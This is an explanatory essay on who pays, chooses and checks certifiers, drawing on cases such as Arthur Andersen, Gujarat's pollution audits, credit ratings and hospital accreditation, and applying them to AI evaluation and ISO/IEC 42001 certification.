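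That October, with an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) looming, Andersen's managers told staff to follow a document policy that most of them had ignored. Staff shredded papers and deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files, stopping only after the SEC served a subpoena. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstruction. According to Greenhouse's *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal*, the fine was only $500,000, but clients had left after the indictment, and the US workforce shrank from 28,000 to a small remaining staff. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the ruling, the judge had not told jurors that they could convict only if Andersen's people knew they were acting corruptly. The decision came too late to save the firm, and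 it did not vindicate the audits, because the charge concerned only the destruction of documents.

Strausz attributes the collapse to reputation, since the public stopped believing Andersen and the firm did not survive. But the effect of the public's reaction is hard to separate from that of the prosecution. NACDL, an association of defence lawyers that supported Andersen in court, describes the firm in *Arthur Andersen, LLP v. United States* as "essentially driven out of business" in the case. Other large auditors have survived serious scandals. Chicago Booth's *Do Audit Firms Care about Reputation?* notes that KPMG remained eligible for federal contracts after paying a record fine over tax shelters in 2005, and that the insurer AIG kept rehiring PwC even though AIG's shareholders had sued PwC. Large companies can't easily abandon an audit firm because they have only a few big ones to choose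 from. A single dominant AI certifier, which Strausz's model favours, would be even harder to abandon.

The prospect of ruin did not deter Andersen in time, whatever caused that ruin. The chairman of a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing said Enron's collapse destroyed $70 billion in wealth and more than 4,000 jobs. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which separated auditing from consulting. Strausz warns that this could backfire, because auditors with less future income have less reason to stay honest. Income from other clients does give an auditor a reason to stay honest, but consulting fees from the client under audit also make that client more expensive to lose.

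The failure is puzzling because, by the simple condition, Andersen should have been easy to deter. Berardino himself argued, as CFO reported, that Enron could not have swayed a $10 billion organisation because it paid only "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees". Enron's $58 million was about 0.6% of the total. If profits were proportional to fees and δ was 0.9, a 0.65% chance of ruin should have been enough to make Andersen refuse. Even at $100 million a year, a 1.1% chance would have been enough.

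Andersen's leaders may have underestimated the danger, but the calculation also treats the firm as a single person. Enron brought in a small part of Andersen's worldwide income but was its largest American client, and it probably mattered far more to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the account. He would have borne much of the loss if Enron left, but only a small part of the loss if Andersen was ruined. An AI certifier could give the final decision to people who do not depend on the client, but Andersen already had a central group of accounting experts and still let Enron use the forbidden method.

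## Does it matter who pays and chooses the certifier?

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays and chooses the certifier comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists and the state's pollution regulator changed how some factories got their auditors and left other factories alone. Enron is a weaker source of evidence. It chose Arthur Andersen and paid its fees, and many people blamed that arrangement for the failed audits, but one collapse isn't enough to tell whether Andersen would have been stricter if somebody else had hired it.

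### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a private auditor's report every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

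But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but factories reported paying about 24,000 ($480) on average. Auditors and factories said some reports sold for as little as $200. At these prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. A random half moved to a new system in which the researchers picked each factory's auditor by lot and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their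 readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories that had stayed in the old system. For particulates, the fine matter in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 7% of these factories as above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

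The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the researchers could rule out that it had simply attracted more honest auditors.

Six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so these had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. Honest audits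 might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had routinely ignored bad results.

The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the factories had polluted heavily before.

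### Which part of the reform worked

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee, the repeat visits or the bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of these would have worked alone. A central fund would not stop a factory from picking a lenient auditor if the factory could still choose. Random assignment would do little good if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. Without repeat visits, auditors might simply have kept the extra money or passed it back to the factory as a kickback.

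There is some evidence on the separate parts, though not from random assignment. Auditors under the new system reported pollution levels about a quarter of a standard deviation above trend when the bonus for accuracy began in the second year. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after engineers recently rechecked one of their factories. Both findings suggest that checking auditors' work mattered, as well as changing who paid them.

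Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence the match, and factories still pay for the audit, but at a fixed price. A factory can therefore no longer use its payment to reward a lenient auditor.

The repeat visits worked because a second team could take the same measurement at the same outlet a few days later. A second laboratory could check an AI certifier's narrower findings similarly, by sending the same requests to the same version of a model. A judgement that a developer manages its risks well would be much harder to check, and paying for accuracy would make little sense if nobody could say what the accurate answer was.

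### Garages that compete for customers

New York State fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test (about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when researchers studied it), so a garage cannot charge more for a pass than for a fail. But car owners choose the garage, and most garages also sell repairs. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities between 2007 and 2010 to see whether those with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

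Each extra rival within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so the increase meant passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The result held after the researchers accounted for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and electricity companies, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. This suggests that the effect of competition was not simply due to nearby garages teaching each other how to cheat or serving owners who looked after their cars better. Among ordinary garages, competition had the largest effect on cars whose tests were easiest to rig, and little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

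Garages had a financial reason to keep owners happy. Owners whose cars failed inspection were 11% less likely to return the following year, and repairs and servicing on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year. In 2010 New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Garages still became more lenient as competition increased, especially new ones, which had few regular customers.

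A fixed fee therefore doesn't make an examiner independent if the client can switch to another one. UL's policy of charging whether or not a product passed worked partly because manufacturers had almost no alternative to UL. An AI certifier that charged a flat fee but also sold security advice to developers would be more like a New York garage than like UL.

Factory audits for large retailers and brands allow a more direct comparison of payers, because sometimes the supplier pays and sometimes the buyer does. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 such audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also reported fewer when one of the auditors had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men. This is weaker evidence than Gujarat's, because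 suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. Still, the study suggests that familiarity and poor training can make an audit lenient even when the buyer pays.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Investors once paid for credit ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In the years between, bond issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P, so researchers can compare how the two agencies rated the same bonds.

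*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The increase saved issuers an average of about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars.

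A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same change and reached a more favourable conclusion. Agencies that charged issuers got better at predicting defaults, and at predicting them early, relative to agencies that investors paid. When they were more optimistic about a company, its later profits tended to be higher. Bonsall attributes this to the extra private information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer. Both studies could be partly right, since an agency might learn more from a client and also feel more pressure to please it. A rule against AI developers paying their auditors could therefore do harm if it left the auditors with less access to the developers' evidence.

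Evidence on competition between agencies is also mixed. Moody's and S&P dominated the market until Fitch, an old but much smaller agency, grew from issuing less than a tenth of the ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly. As Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became a poorer guide to bond prices and defaults. In one comparison, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe investments. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely (ratings that carried no information would give a ratio of 1).

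Fitch might have expanded most where companies were hard to rate, which would produce the same pattern. Becker and Milbourn doubt this, because companies' accounts predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch had a large share. They suggest that competition reduced the future profits that had kept the older agencies careful, which fits Strausz's argument that an honest certifier needs profits to protect. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used a different method to account for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

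*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers ratings of governments' debt from 2000 to 2016, finds that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have rated leniently to win business, though pressure from regulators weakened any such tendency. Competition alone may therefore matter less than whether anyone is watching the agencies.

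### Ratings before the 2008 crisis

The most expensive failure of client-pays involved securities built from American home loans. Banks bundled thousands of mortgages, divided the income into slices with different levels of risk, and paid agencies to rate each slice. Many investors could hold only highly rated securities, so a top rating largely determined whether a slice would sell. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities it rated that highly in 2006, 83% were eventually downgraded.

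Ordinary companies issue bonds only now and then, but a few banks brought the rating agencies a constant stream of mortgage deals. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its next deal to another. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007, though these figures include all its ratings, not just those of mortgage deals. Former employees told the commission that after Moody's became a separate listed company in 2000, managers put more weight on revenue and market share.

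The agencies also made honest mistakes. Their models relied on a history in which house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same error. But a study by Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so at least some of the error came from ignoring what others in the company knew.

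Despite the reforms that followed, issuers still choose the rating agency and pay it. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge upfront for their reviews, so they would be paid even if the bank chose another agency for the final rating. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited the other services that agencies could sell to companies they rated and required federal regulators to rely less on ratings in their own rules. The Senate had voted to end the banks' choice by creating a board that would assign agencies to new securities. The final act only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never set up such a board.

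### Who pays for AI evaluations

Donors have paid for much of the best-known outside testing of frontier models. METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, used donations to grow. Through 2025 it did not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive their users, also started with philanthropic grants and has examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

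A tester funded by grants doesn't lose a fee when it publishes a bad result, but it may still depend on the developer's goodwill. It can't test a model before release unless the developer provides it, and running many tests at the normal price can be expensive. The developer also decides how long the tester has and which internal documents it may read. A tester that expects to ask for access again next year has a reason to soften its criticism. Requiring developers to provide access is a partial remedy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" need to give outside evaluators free access, according to Kahn.

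Brundage's nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), works on audit standards but doesn't carry out audits. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Fathom, several investors and a specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies have also donated, though no executives have. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

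Some of these donors have an interest in the outcome. Fathom promotes a particular model of private verification. The AI Underwriting Company writes standards and sees audits as a way to check compliance with them, so it could gain from a rule that requires audits. But it is also an insurer and would lose money if careless audits let bad risks through, so its position partly resembles that of the fire insurers who backed Merrill. Employees of AI companies may own shares whose value depends on public confidence in AI. AVERI has published the names of its institutional and larger individual donors, so readers can take these interests into account.

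The dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, shows what can happen when readers don't know who paid for a test. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, presented the benchmark in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work only after that announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems said they hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

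Epoch replied that its contract had barred it from disclosing the funding until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was holding back a separate set that OpenAI could not see. Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but a verbal promise that outsiders cannot check is weak support for a public score. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 the following April, the model scored about 10%. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a different setup or a different selection of problems, so the gap from OpenAI's reported score was not proof of cheating.

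Commercial auditors that already examine companies' cybersecurity now sell AI assessments too, usually to the company being assessed. They have many clients outside AI, so losing one developer need not ruin them, but they also compete on price. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors under a White House accord with AI companies. A-LIGN and Schellman would probably both gain from rules that kept out cheaper rivals. But the worry about price is reasonable, because Gujarat's auditors did sell reports for less than an honest audit costs.

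### Ways to change the arrangement

The mildest reform lets the client keep choosing and paying the certifier but stops the fee from depending on the result. It is inexpensive and removes the crudest incentive for leniency, payment only for a favorable result. But as New York's garages show, the client can still reward leniency by returning for next year's test or buying other services. A fixed fee should therefore at least be combined with a ban on selling other services to the same client. Even then, the certifier may be lenient to keep the client.

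Mandatory rotation limits how long a certifier can keep a client. The certifier then gains less by pleasing any one company, and the next certifier may find what the last one missed. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported rotation for company auditors, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit and still produced false reports, because factories could choose another lenient auditor when the limit ran out. Rotation is also wasteful if each new auditor needs months to understand the client. A frontier developer would have to explain its systems and open its most sensitive material to one firm after another.

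Random assignment deals more directly with the problem of clients choosing their certifiers. A certifier can't win more work by being known as lenient, and a client can't dismiss it for being strict. But the method needs enough competent certifiers. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, each would expect to be assigned the same developer again before long, and its staff might still hope for jobs there. A random draw could also assign a specialist in cyberattacks to examine a model's knowledge of biology. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work, which would save effort but give the two sides more time to become friendly.

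Developers could pay into a common fund instead of each paying their own certifier. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund run by an independent nonprofit, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set requirements for assessors, such as good security and experience in attacking AI systems to find weaknesses. It would also approve assessment methods and update them as the technology changed. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in 2023, offers a precedent, since a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first.

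A voluntary fund has much the same problem as a certifier with few clients. If five developers each gave a fifth of the money, any of them could threaten to withdraw 20% of the budget. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but lawmakers would set the amount and could cut it for political reasons. If developers could still choose their assessors, pooling the money would not stop them from looking for lenient ones.

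Certifiers funded by philanthropy don't need fees from developers and can run tests that no customer would buy. But donors can lose interest, or care about some dangers much more than others. A grant to study how models might help make biological weapons won't pay anyone to check whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. Some large donors also made their money in technology or hold shares in AI companies. Grants may be a good way to fund the development of new tests, but they are an uncertain way to pay for the same audit every year.

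The people who rely on a certificate could pay for it, as investors once did for credit ratings. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that this inflates them. But Lucas argues that barring issuers from choosing and paying agencies would not be enough to make ratings accurate, and that revenue from investors might be. An agency that no longer needs to please issuers still needs a reason to do careful work. However, once a rating is public, everyone can use it without paying. With AI, many of the people at risk are not customers, and large business customers would mostly pay for tests that address their own concerns.

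The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these remedies. It proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to finance the system. This is close to the Gujarat arrangement, because paying would not let a developer choose its auditor. To copy the rest of the experiment, the clearinghouse would also have to repeat some of the auditors' tests and pay auditors more for accurate work.

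The clearinghouse's weakest point is probably that a developer could refuse to join if it expected a bad result, or leave after a strict audit, unless its customers, insurers or the law made that expensive. The clearinghouse would also have to win the trust of people who distrust the government. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, and it sees private auditors under federal oversight as a way to keep agencies useful. But the same influence could reach the office that accredits the auditors and assigns them to companies.

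## Who checks the certifiers?

The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal office to accredit AI auditors. Most countries already have a body that accredits certifiers and testing laboratories in other fields, and several of these bodies have recently begun to cover AI. Their record gives some idea of how much such an office could achieve.

### From the certifier to the world body

In the United Kingdom, the British Standards Institution (BSI) can certify the way a company manages AI after auditing it. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), a private company that the government appointed as the country's only accreditation body, has examined BSI. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) does the same job as UKAS but has competitors.

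Certifiers pay the accreditors that examine them, so an accreditor that expels a certifier loses income, just as a certifier does when it turns a client away. UKAS's *Sanctions*, a guide for its customers, lists unpaid fees among the grounds for suspending an accreditation. EU law eases the problem by allowing each country only one national accreditation body and forbidding these bodies to compete. American certifiers have more choice, and a large firm can hold accreditations from several countries. BSI (2026) announced in March that it was the first to hold American, British and Dutch accreditation for certifying AI management.

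A buyer in Japan has little reason to trust UKAS, so accreditation bodies also examine one another. Assessors from other countries visit UKAS every few years, watch its staff at work and report to the group. Bodies that pass sign a mutual recognition arrangement, agreeing to treat one another's accreditations as equal to their own. Until the end of 2025 two organisations ran these arrangements, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories and inspection bodies and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certifiers. According to ENAC, Spain's accreditation body, the two decided to merge in 2019 and legally established their successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, in October 2024. It began full operations on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation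 Organisations* (2026). Its first members included 156 accreditation bodies.

UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* states the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". This saves exporters much repeated testing, but it also means that a certifier approved by the laxest member can sell certificates with the same formal weight as any other. The reviewers come from bodies that will soon be reviewed themselves, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

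### What the assessors see

The International Accreditation Service, an accreditor based in the US, says its assessors review a certifier's management system, visit its offices, check that it has access to the right experts and watch its auditors at work on clients' premises (IAS, 2021). NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's accreditation board, requires the certifier to list its documents and fill in one column of a long checklist before the assessors complete the rest.

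Assessors watch a small number of the certifier's audits, and the auditors know they are there. They don't repeat the audits or approve certificates one by one. IAS requires certifiers to treat all clients as they did during the assessment, but assessors cannot see whether certifiers comply once the assessment is over. In Gujarat, regular recertification did not stop the false readings. They came to light when engineers repeated the measurements, a step that accreditation normally doesn't include.

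Accreditation also covers only the kinds of certification the accreditor has examined. A firm with a long and honest record in food safety can sell AI certificates without having shown anyone that it understands AI. Customers may not notice unless they check which standards the accreditation lists.

### How committees write standards and sell them

Accreditors and certifiers work from written standards, many published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The members of both organisations are national bodies, such as BSI for the United Kingdom, which send experts to technical committees. Many of these experts work for companies with a stake in the outcome. The committee drafts a text, countries comment on it, and the committee seeks consensus before the national bodies vote. Under ISO's rules, consensus doesn't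 require unanimity, but it does require that no important interest keeps opposing the text on a substantial issue. A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

A standard written this way is likely to be acceptable in many countries, but it can leave out difficult questions. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the product of two years of discussions among academics, companies and nonprofits, found that early AI standards focused on how organisations make decisions and gave little direction on what those decisions should achieve. An organisation could therefore follow them in pursuit of safety, efficiency or profit. The group wanted governments rather than standards committees to set such goals, but warned that governments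 had too few people who understood both AI and certification.

ISO and the national standards bodies sell their standards to help pay for their work, so someone who wants to know exactly what an AI certificate means may have to buy the standard first. ISO doesn't certify anyone, but BSI, Britain's national standards body, writes standards, sells them, and also audits and certifies companies for a fee. It convened the British experts who worked on the standard for AI auditors. When that standard came out, BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked auditors and told readers where to buy a copy. BSI had something to gain from the warning, though it may well be right.

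### What re-inspection found in hospitals

The Joint Commission, a private nonprofit that inspects most American hospitals, is an unusually good test case for whether anyone can check a certifier. Hospitals pay it, and it decides whether they meet its standards. This is a certifier's job, although people in health care call it "accrediting" hospitals.

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays only hospitals that meet federal conditions. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it wrote into the law that a hospital approved by the Joint Commission would count as meeting most of these conditions. Other hospitals could have a state agency inspect them. State agencies also re-inspected a sample of the hospitals the Joint Commission had approved.

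The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, compared the two sets of inspections in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004). State inspectors had found serious deficiencies at 157 of 500 approved hospitals. The Joint Commission had missed serious deficiencies at 123 of those 157. The comparison took account of whether each deficiency had probably existed when the Joint Commission came, because hospitals can get worse between visits.

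The re-inspections had shown for years that something was wrong, but the agency that runs Medicare had no power to withdraw the Joint Commission's recognition, because Congress had granted it by law. In 2008 Congress removed this special status, and the Joint Commission now has to win the agency's approval in the same way as its competitors.

Missed deficiencies would matter less if patients did equally well anyway. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) used the records of more than four million Medicare patients to compare 3,337 hospitals that had private approval with 1,063 that relied on state inspection. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at the privately approved hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.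 For common operations, the figure was 2.4% in both groups. Slightly fewer medical patients were readmitted within 30 days at privately approved hospitals (22.4% against 23.2%), while patients rated their experience slightly higher at the state-inspected ones. Hospitals approved by the Joint Commission did no better than those approved by its rivals.

Lam and colleagues' study suggests that paying for the most famous private inspector brought patients little or nothing beyond what a state inspection did. This is uncertain, since the two groups of hospitals differed in many ways besides who inspected them. The study also can't show that inspection is useless, because it had no group of uninspected hospitals.

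### A government list of private laboratories

OSHA, the workplace-safety agency that ended UL's near-monopoly by recognising other laboratories, accredits laboratories itself. Its rules require many kinds of electrical equipment used at work to be approved by a laboratory it recognises. To be recognised under a 1988 regulation, a private laboratory must show that it has the equipment and staff for the tests and is completely independent of manufacturers, vendors and the employers who use the products. It must also inspect factories and check how its mark is used on goods already sold.

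OSHA recognises each laboratory for named test standards and a limited period. It publishes applications and preliminary findings, so a competitor or a union can object before the decision is final. Its staff later return to audit the laboratory. Manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratory, so the "complete independence" OSHA requires does not extend to funding. But the threat of removal is serious, because a laboratory that loses recognition can no longer give manufacturers the approval they need.

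OSHA never has to decide whether a particular toaster is safe, so its officials have fewer chances to favour or punish a manufacturer. People who distrust the government would still depend on it to keep bad laboratories off the list. That is easier to accept for electrical tests, where an assessor can check a laboratory's thermometer against a reference instrument, than for judgments of an AI developer's risk management, where no such instrument exists.

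### The certificate that AI companies hold

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. It requires organisations that develop, provide or use AI to assign responsibility, assess the risks of their systems and the effects on people and society, control the data they use, monitor performance, and respond when something goes wrong. They must also keep records that an auditor can inspect.

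The standard sets no limit on how often a model may give dangerous answers, and each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. A developer could write a procedure for testing whether its model helps people make weapons, run the test, record a bad result, and have a senior manager accept the risk. An auditor would check that the company had followed its procedure and had reasons for its decision. A good auditor would probably ask awkward questions, but the public couldn't learn from the certificate what the test had found.

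*ISO/IEC 42001*, an introduction by the American national standards body ANSI, says the standard "does not certify products or services". This limit is easy to overlook in advertising. CEPA, a policy research centre, lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate's holders, and says AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained theirs for parts of their AI operations. It calls the certificate "AI's first global trust mark" but warns that it doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will be accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

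### What an AI auditor has to know

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), governs the certifiers. Accreditors can assess AI certifiers against it, alongside an older standard for certifiers of management systems in general.

Its rules on independence are fairly strict. A certifier may not sell the same client advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out the client's internal audits under another name. It may not contract out the certification work to another firm. It also needs insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. However, the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

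Auditors need university-level education or its equivalent, at least four years' work in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. They must complete at least 24 hours of training and have some experience of auditing management systems. The audit team has to understand machine learning, data quality, bias and the client's line of business, though no member has to know all of it. The criteria for choosing auditors don't include experience of testing a model or attacking one to find its weaknesses. The team leader would normally have taken part in at least three AI audits, but three information-security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication. Some early certificates may therefore come from teams whose leader had little experience of auditing AI, which is hard to avoid in a new field.

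Before the audit, the certifier must ask the client which material it will not show, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier thinks it cannot do an adequate audit without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the client provides access. But the client pays the certifier, and a lenient certifier could decide that it has seen enough. The certificate must also state that it doesn't entitle the client to label its products.

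### Who has been accredited

ANAB opened its programme for AI certifiers in January 2024 and accredited the first, Schellman, that autumn (Corporate Compliance Insights, *Schellman Becomes Certification Body for ISO AI Standard*, 2024). UKAS was still running its pilot programme in September 2025, when it said that seven certifiers were close to finishing and 12 more were on the way. It also said that its assessors were watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. UKAS's first accreditation went to BSI, which announced it that November (BSI, 2025; BMTA, *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification*, 2026).

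Other certifiers soon gained accreditation. The German certifier DQS (2026) announced its accreditation by ANAB in February, and Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported another British accreditation in March. LRQA and TÜV NORD also have UKAS accreditation. Most of these firms have long certified other management systems, so they don't depend on AI clients for their income.

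### Certificate mills and the Delve allegations

A certificate mill sells certificates after little or no examination. Some mills also falsely claim to be accredited. IAS's *False Claims of Accreditation* names a body in Delaware that issued certificates with the IAS symbol, although IAS had never accredited it for the standard concerned. A public list of accredited certifiers is a good remedy for this kind of fraud, because a customer can look up a certifier in a few minutes.

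An accredited certificate mill is harder to spot than an unaccredited one. Two reporters in Dubai posed as directors of a fictitious electrical firm and bought it an ISO 9001 certificate from the Bureau of Assessment Services, a certifier that the city's accreditation centre had approved. The centre investigated after the story appeared and withdrew the accreditation within three months. Gulf News' *DAC withdraws accreditation, leaving fate of nearly 1,500 certificates hanging in balance* reports that this left the certifier's other clients unsure what their certificates were worth. The centre acted quickly, but only after the reporters had tested the certifier with a fake company, which its own assessors apparently hadn't done.

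In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up valued at $300 million, of helping to produce fake compliance reports. Delve sells software that gathers evidence for audits such as SOC 2, in which accountants assess how a company protects its customers' data, but it isn't a certifier itself. According to Sherry's article *The Delve Scandal*, in the business magazine Inc., the writer alleged that Delve invented records of board meetings and tests, and that firms in its network approved reports without proper checks. A leaked spreadsheet allegedly contained hundreds of SOC 2 reports with the same wording.

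Delve denies this. It says that companies following the same standards will naturally produce similar reports, that its templates are only starting points, and that clients can choose their own auditor or use one from its network of independent firms. Its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. One client, Wispr Flow, audited itself internally and found gaps between its policies and its practice, which is consistent with careless auditing but doesn't prove fraud. Neither article establishes that the central accusations are true.

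The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, had a similar worry about the trade in general. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which doesn't mention Delve, warns that some firms rely too heavily on outside software and produce identical reports, risk assessments and tests for different clients. Accounting firms in the AICPA's programme have another firm review their work every three years. Reviewers who looked at a single SOC 2 file could easily miss the copying, since a copied report may look sensible on its own. The AICPA now tells reviewers to look more closely at how a firm uses such software and, where they see warning signs, to compare several reports, often about five.

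### Where the checking stops

The AICPA also has experts who check the peer reviewers' work. One could ask who checks those experts, and who checks the people above them. Each extra layer costs money, and it adds little if the people in it only read the reports of the layer below.

Peer review avoids an endless chain of checkers. The members of Global Accreditation Cooperation examine one another, so they don't need a higher body to examine them. This works if they fear that one careless member will discredit them all. If they mostly want to avoid trouble, they can all be lenient with one another.

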